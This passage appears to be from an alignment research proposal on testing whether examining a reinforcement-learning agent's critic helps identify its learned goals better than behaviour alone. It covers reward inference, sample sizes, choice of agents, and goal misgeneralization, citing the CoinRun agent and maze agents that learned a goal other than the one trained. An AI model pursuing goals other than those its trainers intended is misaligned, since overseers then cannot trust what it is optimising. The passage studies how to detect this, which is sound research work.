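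The comparison is fair only if the team without critics uses good methods. One such method is the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts an agent's actions. For language models, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes a way to infer a reward from the outputs of a model trained on human feedback. But its training objective penalises the inferred reward especially heavily for rating toxic text above non-toxic text. This builds in what the analysts already expect the model to have learned, so a test with hidden goals would have to exclude such help.

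Suppose one team relies on behaviour alone and identifies 60 percent of the goals, while another also has access to the critics and identifies 75 percent. If the teams study separate sets of agents, each would need about 150 agents for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The choice of agents matters as much as the number. Some should be trained on shaped rewards, where a team that equates high value with a goal will probably do badly. Others should be trained in levels where a proxy always accompanies the reward, because the critic and the policy may then generalise differently. The test should also include agents that use their critics to choose actions, such as DQNs, since reading the critic ought to help more with them than with PPO agents.

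The test should also score predictions of the hidden reward separately from predictions of behaviour, because an agent may not pursue what its trainers rewarded. For the CoinRun agent, the answer "the coin" would have correctly identified the reward but failed to predict the behaviour.

Brown and Young have already done much of the behavioural part of this work by scoring their maze agents' preferences. They also found that agents trained to reach black objects, in mazes whose walls were also black, generalised by shape instead of colour, so knowing the training goal is not enough to identify the goal an agent learned.

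PPO agents normally train with a critic, so examining the critic would require little extra work. Researchers could place each object in the same position in an otherwise identical maze, record the critic's value estimate, and rank the objects by their estimates. They could then check whether this ranking predicts the agent's choices in new mazes better than a ranking based on the agent's earlier choices.
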